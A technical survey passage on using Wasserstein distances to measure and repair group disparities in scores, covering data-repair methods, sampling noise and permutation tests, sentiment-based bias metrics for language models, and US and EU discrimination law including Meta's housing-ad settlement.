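With several features, as with several scores, the institution has to compute the barycenter and the transport plans numerically. A plan computed for one sample doesn't determine where to move a new applicant. The result depends on the units of each feature, and a barycenter of categories such as occupations may contain records that no real person could have.

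*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* repairs new applicants' features with a neural network that learns a direction of movement at every point. The method moves a person's original features in many small steps, following the network's directions, until they reach the equal-weight W2 barycenter. Stopping early gives a partial repair.

The paper tested this on four datasets by training a logistic regression on the repaired data. The ratio in the table is the positive rate of each group other than the favoured one, divided by the favoured group's positive rate and averaged over those groups.

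| Dataset | Features | Groups | Accuracy before | After | Ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 2 | 80.8% | 79.7% | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| COMPAS | 8 | 2 | 69.2% | 67.6% | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Credit default | 22 | 2 | 80.8% | 80.8% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| US youth survey | 5 | 4 | 83.7% | 82.4% | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Repair brought the average ratios close to 1 and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. But the Adult ratio had a standard deviation of 0.17, so individual runs could be far from parity. An older method that computes the barycenter directly from sample points had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the same data, though its accuracy was slightly lower, at 78.8%. Another neural method made the disparity worse, lowering the ratio from 0.51 to 0.36.

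These tests provide little evidence about repair in many dimensions. Three of the datasets have at most eight features, and the one with 22 had almost no disparity before repair. The ratio also measures decisions at a single threshold, and with four groups it can average 1 even when one group is above parity and another is below it.

### Repairing less, or leaving the features alone

Huang and colleagues object that moving all groups to a barycenter changes the data more than necessary and makes the loss of accuracy hard to predict. Moving the groups this way removes every difference between them, including those that don't affect the model's scores. The repaired data may also no longer suit a model already in use.

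One way to repair the data is to keep the classifier $f$ fixed and learn a transformation of its inputs for each group, $T_0$ and $T_1$. The transformations minimize a weighted sum of the classification loss and the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, $f(T_0(X_0))$ and $f(T_1(X_1))$. The transformed features can still differ between groups. When the data change, the institution retrains the transformations without changing the classifier. However, the repair is designed for one classifier, so it offers no guarantee for another model trained on the same data. The institution must also be able to compute the classifier's gradients.

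Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues point out in *FairWASP* that changing customers' or patients' records may itself be unethical or illegal. Their method duplicates or deletes whole rows without editing them. The resulting dataset is the closest to the original in Wasserstein distance, subject to every group's rate of positive outcomes being within a tolerance of the overall rate. In the version of Adult used for the flow-matching tests, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. The method would duplicate or delete rows to bring both rates near 25%.

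Equalizing the base rates removes the lower limit that calibration places on W1, but only for the altered dataset. It does not make the groups' features alike, so a model trained on the new data can still give women and men different score distributions.

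## Measuring the distance from samples, including language-model text

Penalties and data repair aim for a distance of zero, but an auditor who measures the distance on samples will almost never get zero, even if the groups' score distributions are identical. Two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance. These differences can cancel out when the auditor compares mean scores, but they accumulate in W1 because it adds up absolute gaps.

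### How much distance chance produces

Suppose two groups share the distribution function $F$, and the auditor samples $n$ people from each. At a threshold $t$, the gap between the samples' positive rates has a mean of zero and a variance of $2F(t)(1-F(t))/n$. In large samples the gap is roughly normal, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Averaging over thresholds gives

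$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1 \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}} \int_0^1 \sqrt{F(t)\,(1-F(t))}\; dt$$

For scores spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the integral is $\pi/8$, so the expected distance is about $0.44/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.044 with 100 people in each group and 0.014 with 1,000. If the samples differ in size, the expected distance depends mostly on the smaller one, so comparing 100 people with a million still gives 0.031.

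W2 can be much noisier than W1 when estimated from samples. *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* (2018) notes that when two distributions are equal, the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate requires a quantile function without jumps. A gap in the middle of the scores creates such a jump. If half of a group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8, two samples of 1,000 from that group are on average 0.011 apart under W1 and 0.074 under W2. On a bounded scale, W1 keeps the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for any distribution.

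The upward error shrinks as the real gap grows, so it is largest for models that are close to fair. If one group has the higher positive rate at every threshold, by more than the sampling noise, W1 equals the difference in means, which can be estimated from a sample without bias.

### Small and intersecting groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common summaries of disparity, including the average absolute deviation of groups from the mean, have this upward error. The error is largest when some groups are small, and groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines several attributes. In the Adult data, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one.

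The weighted distance to the reference behaves the same way. Suppose an auditor randomly splits 1,000 people with uniform scores into $K$ equal groups, so that no real disparity exists. With the pooled distribution as the reference, the expected weighted distance is about $0.31\sqrt{(K-1)/1000}$.

| Number of groups | People in each | Expected total from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.010 |
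| 8 | 125 | 0.026 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.062 |

The last figure is larger than the lender's total of 0.056. An auditor who splits people by sex, five ethnic categories and four age bands gets 40 groups, and could mistake this noise for discrimination.

Sampling noise tends to make the smallest group look furthest from the reference. If one group has 100 people and another has 9,900, and both have the same uniform distribution, their expected distances to the pooled distribution are 0.031 and 0.0003. Weighting by population nearly removes the small group's noise from the total, but it also hides that group's real gaps, because the group counts for so little. Weighting the groups equally gives an average of 0.016, nearly all of it from the small group's noise.

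Even less data is available for measures that need true outcomes. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained models to predict occupations from samples of different sizes. With the smaller samples, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates for surgeons sometimes changed sign between samples. At the smallest size, the test set had only 41 predicted surgeons. A simpler gap that used all the predicted surgeons, not only the correct predictions, varied less. W1 between score distributions has a similar advantage because it uses everyone's score.

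### Testing for a real gap

A permutation test compares the measured distance with the distances that would arise by chance. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for any metric. The steps for W1 are as follows.

1. Compute the distance between the groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among all the people, keeping the group sizes the same, and compute the distance again.
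3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. This share is the p-value.

The lender has only sixteen applicants, so the distance can be computed for all 1,820 ways of choosing which four belong to B. The average is 0.151, and 929 of the choices (51%) give at least 0.15, the value for the lender's actual groups. If these sixteen people are a sample of a larger population, their scores provide no evidence that the groups differ in that population. With 1,600 applicants in the same proportions, shuffled labels would give an average distance of only about 0.015, so a distance of 0.15 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

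The same test works for several groups. Shuffling the group labels doesn't change any scores, so the pooled distribution stays fixed. If the reference is a barycenter, the auditor has to recompute it after every shuffle.

DiCiccio and colleagues warn that people often misuse permutation tests. The test is exact only for the hypothesis that the groups' distributions are identical. Suppose 900 people in one group and 100 in another have the same mean score, but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. Shuffling the group labels mixes the two spreads and understates how much the small group's mean varies. A test for equal means with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 36%. DiCiccio and colleagues fix this by dividing the difference in means by its standard error. The fix is unnecessary for W1, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. The distributions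 in this example differ, so rejection by a W1 test would be correct.

A low p-value does not mean that the gap is large. With 100,000 people in each group, the distance expected from chance alone is 0.0014, so the test would easily detect a distance of 0.005, which few people would care about. The test also cannot show that a distance is within a tolerance such as 0.05, because the shuffles simulate a gap of zero. For very small groups, *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) offers another test, MATCH, to check whether a classification metric is meaningful or a product of sampling.

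### Confidence intervals

The auditor needs a confidence interval to judge the size of a gap. The central limit theorem in the 2018 paper provides a basis for one by showing that estimated transport costs are approximately normal in large samples. The approximation is poor when W1 is near zero, where an estimate can err in only one direction.

The bootstrap, which many auditors would use, measures how much a result varies by drawing new samples from the existing one. Each new sample adds its own noise to the noise already in the data. For two identical groups of 100 people with uniform scores, the measured distance averages 0.044 in the original samples and about 0.063 in the bootstrap samples. The true distance is zero, and the usual bootstrap interval would almost certainly exclude it.

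Lum and colleagues solve this problem for a different summary, the variance of a performance measure across groups. The expected variance in a sample is the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance, so they subtract an estimate of that average. They subtract again for the noise that the bootstrap adds. After this correction, differences in the Adult data that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

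W1 has no such exact correction because it uses absolute gaps. An auditor could subtract the average distance obtained with shuffled labels, but this would overcorrect when the real gap is large. It is safer to report both the measured distance and the shuffled average.

### The sample-size bound

Jiang and colleagues give a guarantee for the criterion itself. Let $K$ be the number of groups and $N$ the size of the smallest group's sample or of the sample representing the barycenter, whichever is less. If the distribution functions are continuous and

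$$N \ge \frac{16\, K^2 \log(2K/\delta)\, \max(1, L)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weighted distance is at most the measured one plus $\epsilon$. Here $L$ is an upper limit on any group's distance to the barycenter. For scores between 0 and 1, no distance exceeds 1, so the last factor in the numerator is 1.

Under this bound, an auditor would need about 112,000 people in each of two groups, or 520,000 in each of four, to have 95% confidence that the true distance is at most 0.05 above the measured one. For two groups, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution function can be from the true one, gives nearly the same assurance. It implies that about 3,500 people per group are enough to estimate W1 within 0.05. The original bound therefore proves that the measurement works with enough data, but it isn't useful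 for planning an audit.

The bound also applies only to a model chosen without looking at the sample. Training can fit chance patterns in the sample, and the bound does not account for how many models training searched through. An institution that matches quantiles on a sample and then measures the distance on the same people will find nearly zero by construction. The audit needs people whose data were not used to train the model, compute the adjustment or choose the strength of a penalty.

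Distances measured on held-out data are still noisy, as the German Credit results show. Jiang and colleagues' test set had 330 people in two age groups. With uniform scores, chance alone would produce a distance of at least 0.034. The distance after quantile matching was 0.023, which gives no sign of a remaining gap. The penalized model's distance was 0.003, so far below the chance level that its scores were probably bunched together. This fits the earlier evidence that the model gave almost everyone the same decision.

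### Scoring text from language models

A language model produces text instead of a score, so an auditor has to score the text with a classifier before computing W1. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced this use of W1 in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, where they asked whether a model writes more positively about some people than others.

They wrote ten sentence openings, or templates, for each of three attributes, with a blank for a country, an occupation or a name. One occupation template is "My friend is a/an ..., and we". They filled the blanks with 10 countries, 29 occupations, or 17 male and 17 female names, and sampled 1,000 continuations of each prompt. A sentiment classifier then scored every continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

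Each country and each occupation is a group of its own, while the names form two groups, male and female. The group metric is

$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_a W_1(P_a, P_*)$$

where $P_a$ is the distribution of sentiment scores for group $a$, and $P_*$ is the distribution for the whole evaluation set. This is the weighted distance to the pooled distribution with equal weights. Since every group has the same number of continuations, equal weights are also the groups' shares of the evaluation set.

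Their second metric, I.F., compares pairs of prompts. For each template, it takes W1 between the scores for one filling and the scores for another, such as "baker" and "accountant", then averages over all pairs and templates. It is counterfactual in the sense that only the sensitive word changes.

The group metric (G.F.) can miss differences that the counterfactual metric (I.F.) detects. Suppose that in one template every continuation scores 0.8 for bakers and 0.2 for accountants, and in another template the scores are reversed. I.F. is 0.6, but across the two templates each occupation has half of its scores at 0.2 and half at 0.8, so G.F. is zero. When each filling is its own group, as with countries and occupations, G.F. is never larger than I.F., because mixing scores across templates and groups can reduce the average distance but not increase it.

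### What Huang and colleagues found

In their opening example, GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, continued the template about a friend more positively for a baker than for an accountant. W1 between the two sets of 1,000 scores was 0.13, which means that the share of continuations counted as positive differed by 13 percentage points, averaged over sentiment thresholds. Two samples of this size from the same uniform distribution would have a W1 of about 0.014 by chance, so the gap for this prompt and classifier is too large to be sampling noise.

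Results for countries need more caution. Huang and colleagues tried a large list of countries and kept those that tended to lead to the most positive or most negative text, including Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland, so their averages describe these extremes rather than a typical pair of countries.

They also tried to reduce the gaps in two models they had trained, one on news articles and one on Wikipedia. They swapped the sensitive word in a training sentence and penalized the difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions. Penalizing W1 directly would have taken too much computation, because it would have meant sampling thousands of continuations at every training step. One form of the penalty compared the whole representations, and the other compared only the features that a sentiment classifier extracted from them.

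Both forms lowered both metrics. As a check, the team had people rate the sentiment of 50 sampled sentences per prompt, then computed the counterfactual metric from those ratings. With the sentiment penalty, the distance between prompts about a designer and an accountant fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the distance between "Libya is" and "Iceland is" fell from 0.291 to 0.155.

With only fifty sentences per prompt, two prompts with the same underlying score distribution would still be about 0.075 apart on average if raters used three equally spaced values equally often. The first reduction brought the distance down to this noise level, so a better model could not reliably have scored lower. The second reduction left a distance about twice the noise level, so some gap probably remains.

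The penalties made the continuations less relevant to the prompts. A model can reach a distance of zero by ignoring the occupation in the prompt, and the penalties pushed the models toward doing this. In these results for occupation prompts in the news model, a continuation counts as relevant if an automatic measure of its similarity to the prompt exceeds a set level.

| Training | Relevant continuations | Continuations that mention the occupation | Perplexity |
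|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| Weakest sentiment penalty | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| Strongest sentiment penalty | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |
| Strongest representation penalty | 5.9% | 1.8% | 18.5 |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, barely changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. With an even stronger representation penalty, the model wrote almost identical text about a sheriff and a designer. The sentiment penalty worked better than the representation penalty, achieving lower distances at similar levels of relevance.

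### Is the classifier biased?

W1 between sentiment scores depends on both the language model's behaviour and the classifier's. If a classifier scores any sentence containing "accountant" 0.05 too low, it will create a distance of 0.05 between texts that are otherwise identical. The same error could also hide a real gap in the other direction. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that found race and gender biases in more than 200 sentiment systems.

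They therefore used three classifiers: Google's commercial service, a neural network and a simple count of positive and negative words. The word count was 70% accurate on a standard test, compared with 93% for the network, but it had no learned associations with occupations or countries. The penalties reduced the distances under all three classifiers, which is good evidence that the improvement was not an artefact of one of them. The size of a distance is less reliable, because the classifiers spread their scores differently over the scale.

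The scores also correlated with human ratings of 100 sentences, at 0.75, 0.79 and 0.67 respectively. These correlations don't rule out bias, because a classifier could rank sentences well overall and still score every sentence about one group slightly too low. A more direct check is to take finished texts, swap only the sensitive word and score them again, since any distance between the two sets of scores must come from the classifier.

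### What sentiment misses

If a model recommended nursing to women and medicine to men in equally cheerful language, the sentiment distance would be zero. Xu, Wang and colleagues make this objection in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) and add that chatbots' responses are usually neutral or positive. A small sentiment distance is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment for a modern chatbot than it was for GPT-2.

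Their alternative, FiSCo, splits each response into separate claims and uses a language model to check whether another response supports them. It then tests whether responses to different groups agree less than responses to the same group. In a test with 82 questions, each method classified two sets of responses as coming from the same persona or different ones. FiSCo's results matched the correct answers at a rate of 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the sentiment metric.

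That comparison puts the sentiment metric at a disadvantage, because each set had only ten responses. If both sets of ten scores were drawn from the same uniform distribution on [0, 1], W1 would still average about 0.14 by chance, which is more than the gap between bakers and accountants. The personas also differed in more than gender. In one example, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years of experience, so good career advice should differ between them. The test therefore measures sensitivity to content, which FiSCo has, rather than the ability to recognize unfair treatment.

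With ten responses per group, FiSCo compares 100 pairs across groups with 90 pairs within them. Its test treats these pairs as independent, although they come from only 20 responses. This can make differences look more certain than they are. Xu and colleagues could avoid the problem by shuffling the group labels of whole responses.

The objection about content applies to the sentiment score, not to W1, because an auditor can replace the sentiment classifier with one that scores the seniority of a recommended job or the strength of a reference letter. But W1 reflects only differences in the chosen score, so the auditor must decide in advance what to look for.

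### Toolkits and newer measures

*LangFair*, a software package from CVS Health (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), includes sentiment metrics based on Huang and colleagues' work. Users supply prompts from their own application instead of using fixed templates, which is better for auditing a particular product because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. The package checks whether the prompts mention a protected group and, if they do, swaps the group and compares the responses. By default, it uses a single sentiment classifier, VADER, so a careful user would repeat the measurement with another.

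Researchers also use the two metrics to check new ones. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, propose BiasLens, a way to look for bias in a model's internal representations without test prompts for each group. They adapted Huang and colleagues' metrics to sentiment classification of reviews and, for each model, ranked six concepts, such as food and service, by measured bias. The table gives the rank correlations with BiasLens.

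| Model | Counterfactual metric (I.F.) | Group metric (G.F.) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.71 | 1.00 |

Gao and colleagues describe the agreement with established metrics as strong, but six concepts are too few to support that. A rank correlation on six items has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and only one of these does. The two older metrics also disagree with each other in the last row. On Llama, the group metric ranks the concepts exactly as BiasLens does, so its correlation with the counterfactual metric must be −0.71. Two auditors could therefore reach nearly opposite conclusions if each reported a different one of these metrics.

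### Human survey answers as the reference

Other work compares a model's answers with those of real people. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) told three models to answer as one of 63 personas, defined by country, sex, age and education. They asked each persona 100 times how important God is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then measured W1 to the World Values Survey answers from people of the same description, and divided by 9 so that the largest possible distance was 1. W1 suits such scales because it treats answering 9 instead of 10 as a smaller error than answering 1 instead of 10.

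Here each group has its own reference, so the distance measures accuracy rather than parity. In the survey, the average answer is 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States. A model that reproduced both populations perfectly would have a distance of zero, even though its distributions for the two groups would be very different.

| Country of the personas | Bielik-11B (from Poland) | Gemma3-12B (from the United States) | Qwen3-4B (from China) |
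|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country (Slovakia was used in place of Poland, which the survey data lacked). Qwen did worst on China, because it mostly answered 7 or 8 while 52% of Chinese respondents had answered 1. The results come from one question and three fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about culture in general.

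Czolgowski and Iyasele dropped personas with fewer than 10 survey respondents and computed bootstrap intervals, whose width fell from about 0.30 with 10 respondents to less than 0.05 with more than 300. They ranked personas by the lower end of the interval to find the worst ones, so that a small group would not top the list through noise alone. The distances themselves are still biased upward. With 10 respondents whose answers are spread over the whole scale, even a perfect model would score about 0.1.

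They then trained Bielik further on its five worst personas, all American, using their answers to other survey questions. The average distance for those five fell by 16.8%. When they ranked all 63 personas again, the five worst were all elderly and Chinese.

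## Who is moved up or down, and what the law allows

The lender can close the gap between its groups by raising B's scores, lowering A's, or doing both. The reference determines which. The table shows how quantile matching changes each score under the two barycenters.

| Quarter of the group | A, W1 barycenter | B, W1 barycenter | A, W2 barycenter | B, W2 barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | +0.2 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
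| Second | 0 | +0.1 | −0.025 | +0.075 |
| Third | 0 | +0.1 | −0.025 | +0.075 |
| Highest | 0 | +0.2 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

The W1 barycenter raises B's scores without lowering anyone's only because B, the lower-scoring group, is the minority. If A made up 25% of applicants and B 75%, the W1 barycenter would be B's distribution. Every A applicant would lose 0.1 or 0.2, and nobody would gain. With two groups of unequal size, the majority's scores never move, so the minority's scores rise if they started lower and fall if they started higher.

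Under the W2 barycenter, each group moves a share of the gap equal to the other group's weight, which follows from the barycenter formula in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022). With equal weights instead of population weights, A and B would each move half the gap, and the lender's average score would fall from 0.5625 to 0.525 because A, whose scores drop, is larger than B, whose scores rise.

With three groups, some members of a group can gain while others lose. In the earlier example with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the W1 barycenter lowers the top half of A and raises the bottom half of B. Everyone in C starts at 0.6. Matching lowers a random quarter of them to 0.3 and another quarter to 0.5, and raises a quarter to 0.7.

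### Pay, budgets and limited places

When the scores are salaries, *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* gives a formula for the change in pay. Take one candidate from each group, both at the same within-group rank, with market salaries $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the groups have shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, matching to the W2 barycenter changes the pair's total pay by

$$\Delta = (p_2 - p_1)(f_2 - f_1)$$

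Suppose the minority has a 10% share, and a minority candidate at some rank earns 50,000 while the majority candidate at the same rank earns 60,000. After the adjustment, both receive 59,000. The minority candidate gains 9,000, the majority candidate loses 1,000, and the pair's total rises by 8,000. If the minority candidate had earned 60,000 and the majority candidate 50,000, both would receive 51,000 and the total would fall by 8,000.

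The employer's total payroll stays the same in both cases, but it would change under the W1 barycenter. Everyone at that rank would then earn 60,000 in the first case, which costs an extra 1,000 per employee on average, and 50,000 in the second, which saves the same amount.

Often the limit is on places instead of money. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that most tools for fair machine learning ignore such limits, although a university can't give every student a scholarship. Suppose the lender can make only four loans to its sixteen applicants. Before matching, the three A applicants at 0.9 get loans, and a lottery decides which of the four people at 0.7, three of whom are in A, gets the fourth. After matching, the top quarter of each group gets the loans. The B applicant at 0.7, who had a 25% chance of a loan, is now certain to get one,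 and the three A applicants at 0.7 each lose their 25% chance.

That result is the same for any reference that keeps the ranks distinct. When the number of places is fixed, only the order of applicants matters, so if a reference raises B's scores without lowering A's, A still loses places.

### Levelling down

W1 treats a fall in one group's scores the same as an equal rise in another's. A lender that refused everyone would have a distance of zero. Philosophers call it levelling down when an institution achieves equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. The W1 barycenter levels down whenever a minority scores higher than the majority and places are not limited.

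The objection is strong if disparities are wrong because they harm the disadvantaged group, since lowering everyone else's scores doesn't reduce that harm. It is weaker if the higher scores were inflated, say by biased records, because lowering them then corrects an error. It doesn't apply directly when places are limited, because a place one applicant loses goes to another. Studies of fairness methods usually report total error and remaining disparity, which don't show whether a method raised one group's scores or lowered another's. An institution that lowers scores should at least report the losses and explain what lowering the scores achieves.

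One reply is to choose a reference that only raises scores. The lowest such reference takes the highest of the groups' scores at each rank:

$$Q_{\text{up}}(v) = \max_a Q_a(v)$$

For the lender this is A's distribution, so it changes 3.75% of decisions, just as the W1 barycenter does. If B were the 75% majority, raising it to A's level would change 11.25%. In the three-group example, the new scores would be 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and 14.5% of decisions would change, compared with 9% for the W1 barycenter. The new scores would average 0.70, but if the original scores were accurate, only 55.5% of people would repay. The lender would make more bad loans, and if it raised its threshold to avoid them, it would refuse some people it used to approve.

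"Up" has to mean better for the person. A higher reoffending risk score is worse for a defendant, so in that case the reference would take the lowest score at each rank.

Another reply is to set a minimum standard for every group instead of equalizing the distributions. Suppose the lender's scores are accurate and its threshold is 0.65. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 67% in group A but only 39% in group B. A rule might require at least 60% in each group. The lender can comply by lowering its threshold to 0.55 for everyone, which raises B's figure to 72% and changes nothing for A. Nobody loses a loan, and the lender doesn't have to look at anyone's group.

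To meet the minimum, the lender has to approve another quarter of B, 40% of whom will default. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and checking that it is met requires outcome data. The minimum doesn't limit how far apart the groups can be above it, and W1 between them is still 0.15. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a lender, because the standard concerns the people the lender wrongly refuses. The standard is a poor fit for an institution whose main concern is unequal representation.

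### Do equal ranks deserve equal scores?

Quantile matching assumes that people with the same rank in their own groups should get the same score. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* states this as the philosophy behind its salary rule. The assumption is reasonable if the groups have the same underlying quality and the model ranks people equally well within each group. When base rates differ, people dispute whether the groups have the same underlying quality.

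Ranks also depend on who applies. If women apply for a job only when they are highly qualified while men apply more freely, the middle-ranked woman is better qualified than the middle-ranked man, but matching gives them the same score. An applicant's score can also rise when weaker members of the same group apply.

Unequal accuracy causes a different problem. Suppose two groups of equal size each repay half of their loans, but the lender knows less about group 2, perhaps because its members have short credit histories. All the original scores are calibrated probabilities.

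| | Group 1, old score | Group 2, old score | New score for both (W2 barycenter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Lower half | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

W1 between the groups is 0.3, due entirely to the difference in information. Matching spreads out group 2's scores as if the lender knew more about its members than it does. At a threshold of 0.7, the lender approved nobody in group 2 before matching and now approves the upper half, 40% of whom will default. At a threshold of 0.3, it approved everyone in group 2 before matching and now refuses the lower half, although their 40% chance of repaying is above the threshold.

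At a threshold of 0.5, matching changes no decisions. The lender still approves 90% of the people who would repay in group 1 and only 60% in group 2. Moving scores can't fix this, because the lender needs better data to tell which rejected applicants in group 2 would repay. An institution should check how well the scores predict outcomes within each group before matching ranks.

### The law in the United States

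In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. Quantile matching may reduce disparate impact through disparate treatment, because two applicants from different groups with the same original score can get different new scores. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) illustrates this conflict with the views of two Supreme Court justices. Harry Blackmun wrote in 1978 that treating some people equally requires treating them differently, while John Roberts wrote in 2007 that the way to stop racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race.

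Franks and Miroshnikov, who worked at the lender Discover, explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act bar lenders from using attributes such as race and sex in lending decisions. They therefore reject transport maps that need group labels and use group-blind corrections instead. An institution may be liable for disparate treatment even if it was trying to avoid disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a fire department had committed disparate treatment by refusing to promote white firefighters. The department had feared a disparate-impact suit because Black and Hispanic candidates had failed the promotion test more often.

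A large gap can still be evidence of disparate impact. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), but the plaintiff must also identify a policy that causes the gap. The defendant can then show that the policy serves a legitimate purpose, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose. W1 could help with the first step, and with the last by comparing alternative models. Gaps at the thresholds the lender uses would be more direct evidence than W1, which averages over all thresholds. The population-weighted total would be worse evidence than either when the affected group is small.

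Federal agencies have since moved away from disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order says that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts. In an August supplement, it proposed removing similar rules for recipients of its funding.

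The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone further on credit. Its new rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

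The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Seven agencies then withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Lenders now have less legal room to openly raise one group's chances of getting credit.

None of this repeals the statutes or the 2015 ruling. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026) describes the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organizations representing the plaintiffs. Fourteen state attorneys general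 have said they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

Lenders still have good reason to measure the distance between groups, because private plaintiffs and states may use the gap against them. Correcting the gap with a separate map for each group is riskier, because the retreat from disparate impact leaves the ban on disparate treatment in place. Group-blind methods and better data are safer, although a court could ask why a lender chose one model over another.

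### Insurance pricing and European law

In insurance, a higher score means a higher price. Charpentier and colleagues studied motor-insurance data in which the yearly chance of a claim was 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. If every claim costs the same, an insurer can equalize average premiums by raising women's by 5.8% and lowering men's by 3%. But this scaling doesn't account for differences in the shape of the two distributions, so the researchers move both groups' scores to the W2 barycenter instead.

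The choice of barycenter matters to an insurer because its predictions need to be right on average, which actuaries call the balance property. The W2 barycenter has this property, unlike the W1 barycenter. The figures imply that men hold nearly two thirds of the policies, so the W1 barycenter would be the men's distribution. Women would pay about 9% more on average, men would pay the same, and the insurer would collect about 3% more than it needs to cover expected claims.

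A 2004 European Union directive requires gender-neutral premiums. If that means equal price distributions for men and women, the barycenter achieves it. If it means that sex must not affect anyone's price, the correction could be illegal, because a man and a woman with identical cars and driving records could get different premiums. The directive's wording concerns differences in individuals' premiums, which favours the second reading. An insurer could avoid this problem with a group-blind method, but the two price distributions would match less exactly.

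European law is otherwise more favourable to measures of this kind. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a study of fairness metrics under EU non-discrimination law, recommends "bias transforming" metrics to support substantive equality, which concerns people's actual outcomes as well as their formal treatment. These metrics, including W1 between groups' scores, do not treat recorded outcomes as the standard of fairness. The recommendation supports measuring the gap but does not settle whether an insurer may set prices by sex to close it.

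### Housing advertisements on Meta

Meta has used a Wasserstein-1 distance under a court settlement. The United States accused it of discrimination in housing advertising, and in June 2022 Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads (Justice Department, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). The independent reviewer's report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), confirms that the system's "variance" is an earth mover's distance, or W1.

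For each ad, Meta compares the people who were eligible to see it with the people who did. If moving a view from one sex to the other counts as a distance of 1, and women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 42% of the actual audience, the variance for sex is 8%. The settlement sets the share of ads that must stay within each limit. These are the results for ads with at least 300 views between May and August 2024.

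| Characteristic | Limit on variance | Required share of ads | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, although 36% of these ads still had a racial variance above 5%. The distance works differently here because sex and race are unordered categories. If every move between categories counts equally, W1 is the same as total variation and loses its usual advantage of counting small moves less than large ones. The reference also differs from ad to ad, so an ad whose eligible audience is almost entirely white has a variance of zero if its actual audience is equally white.

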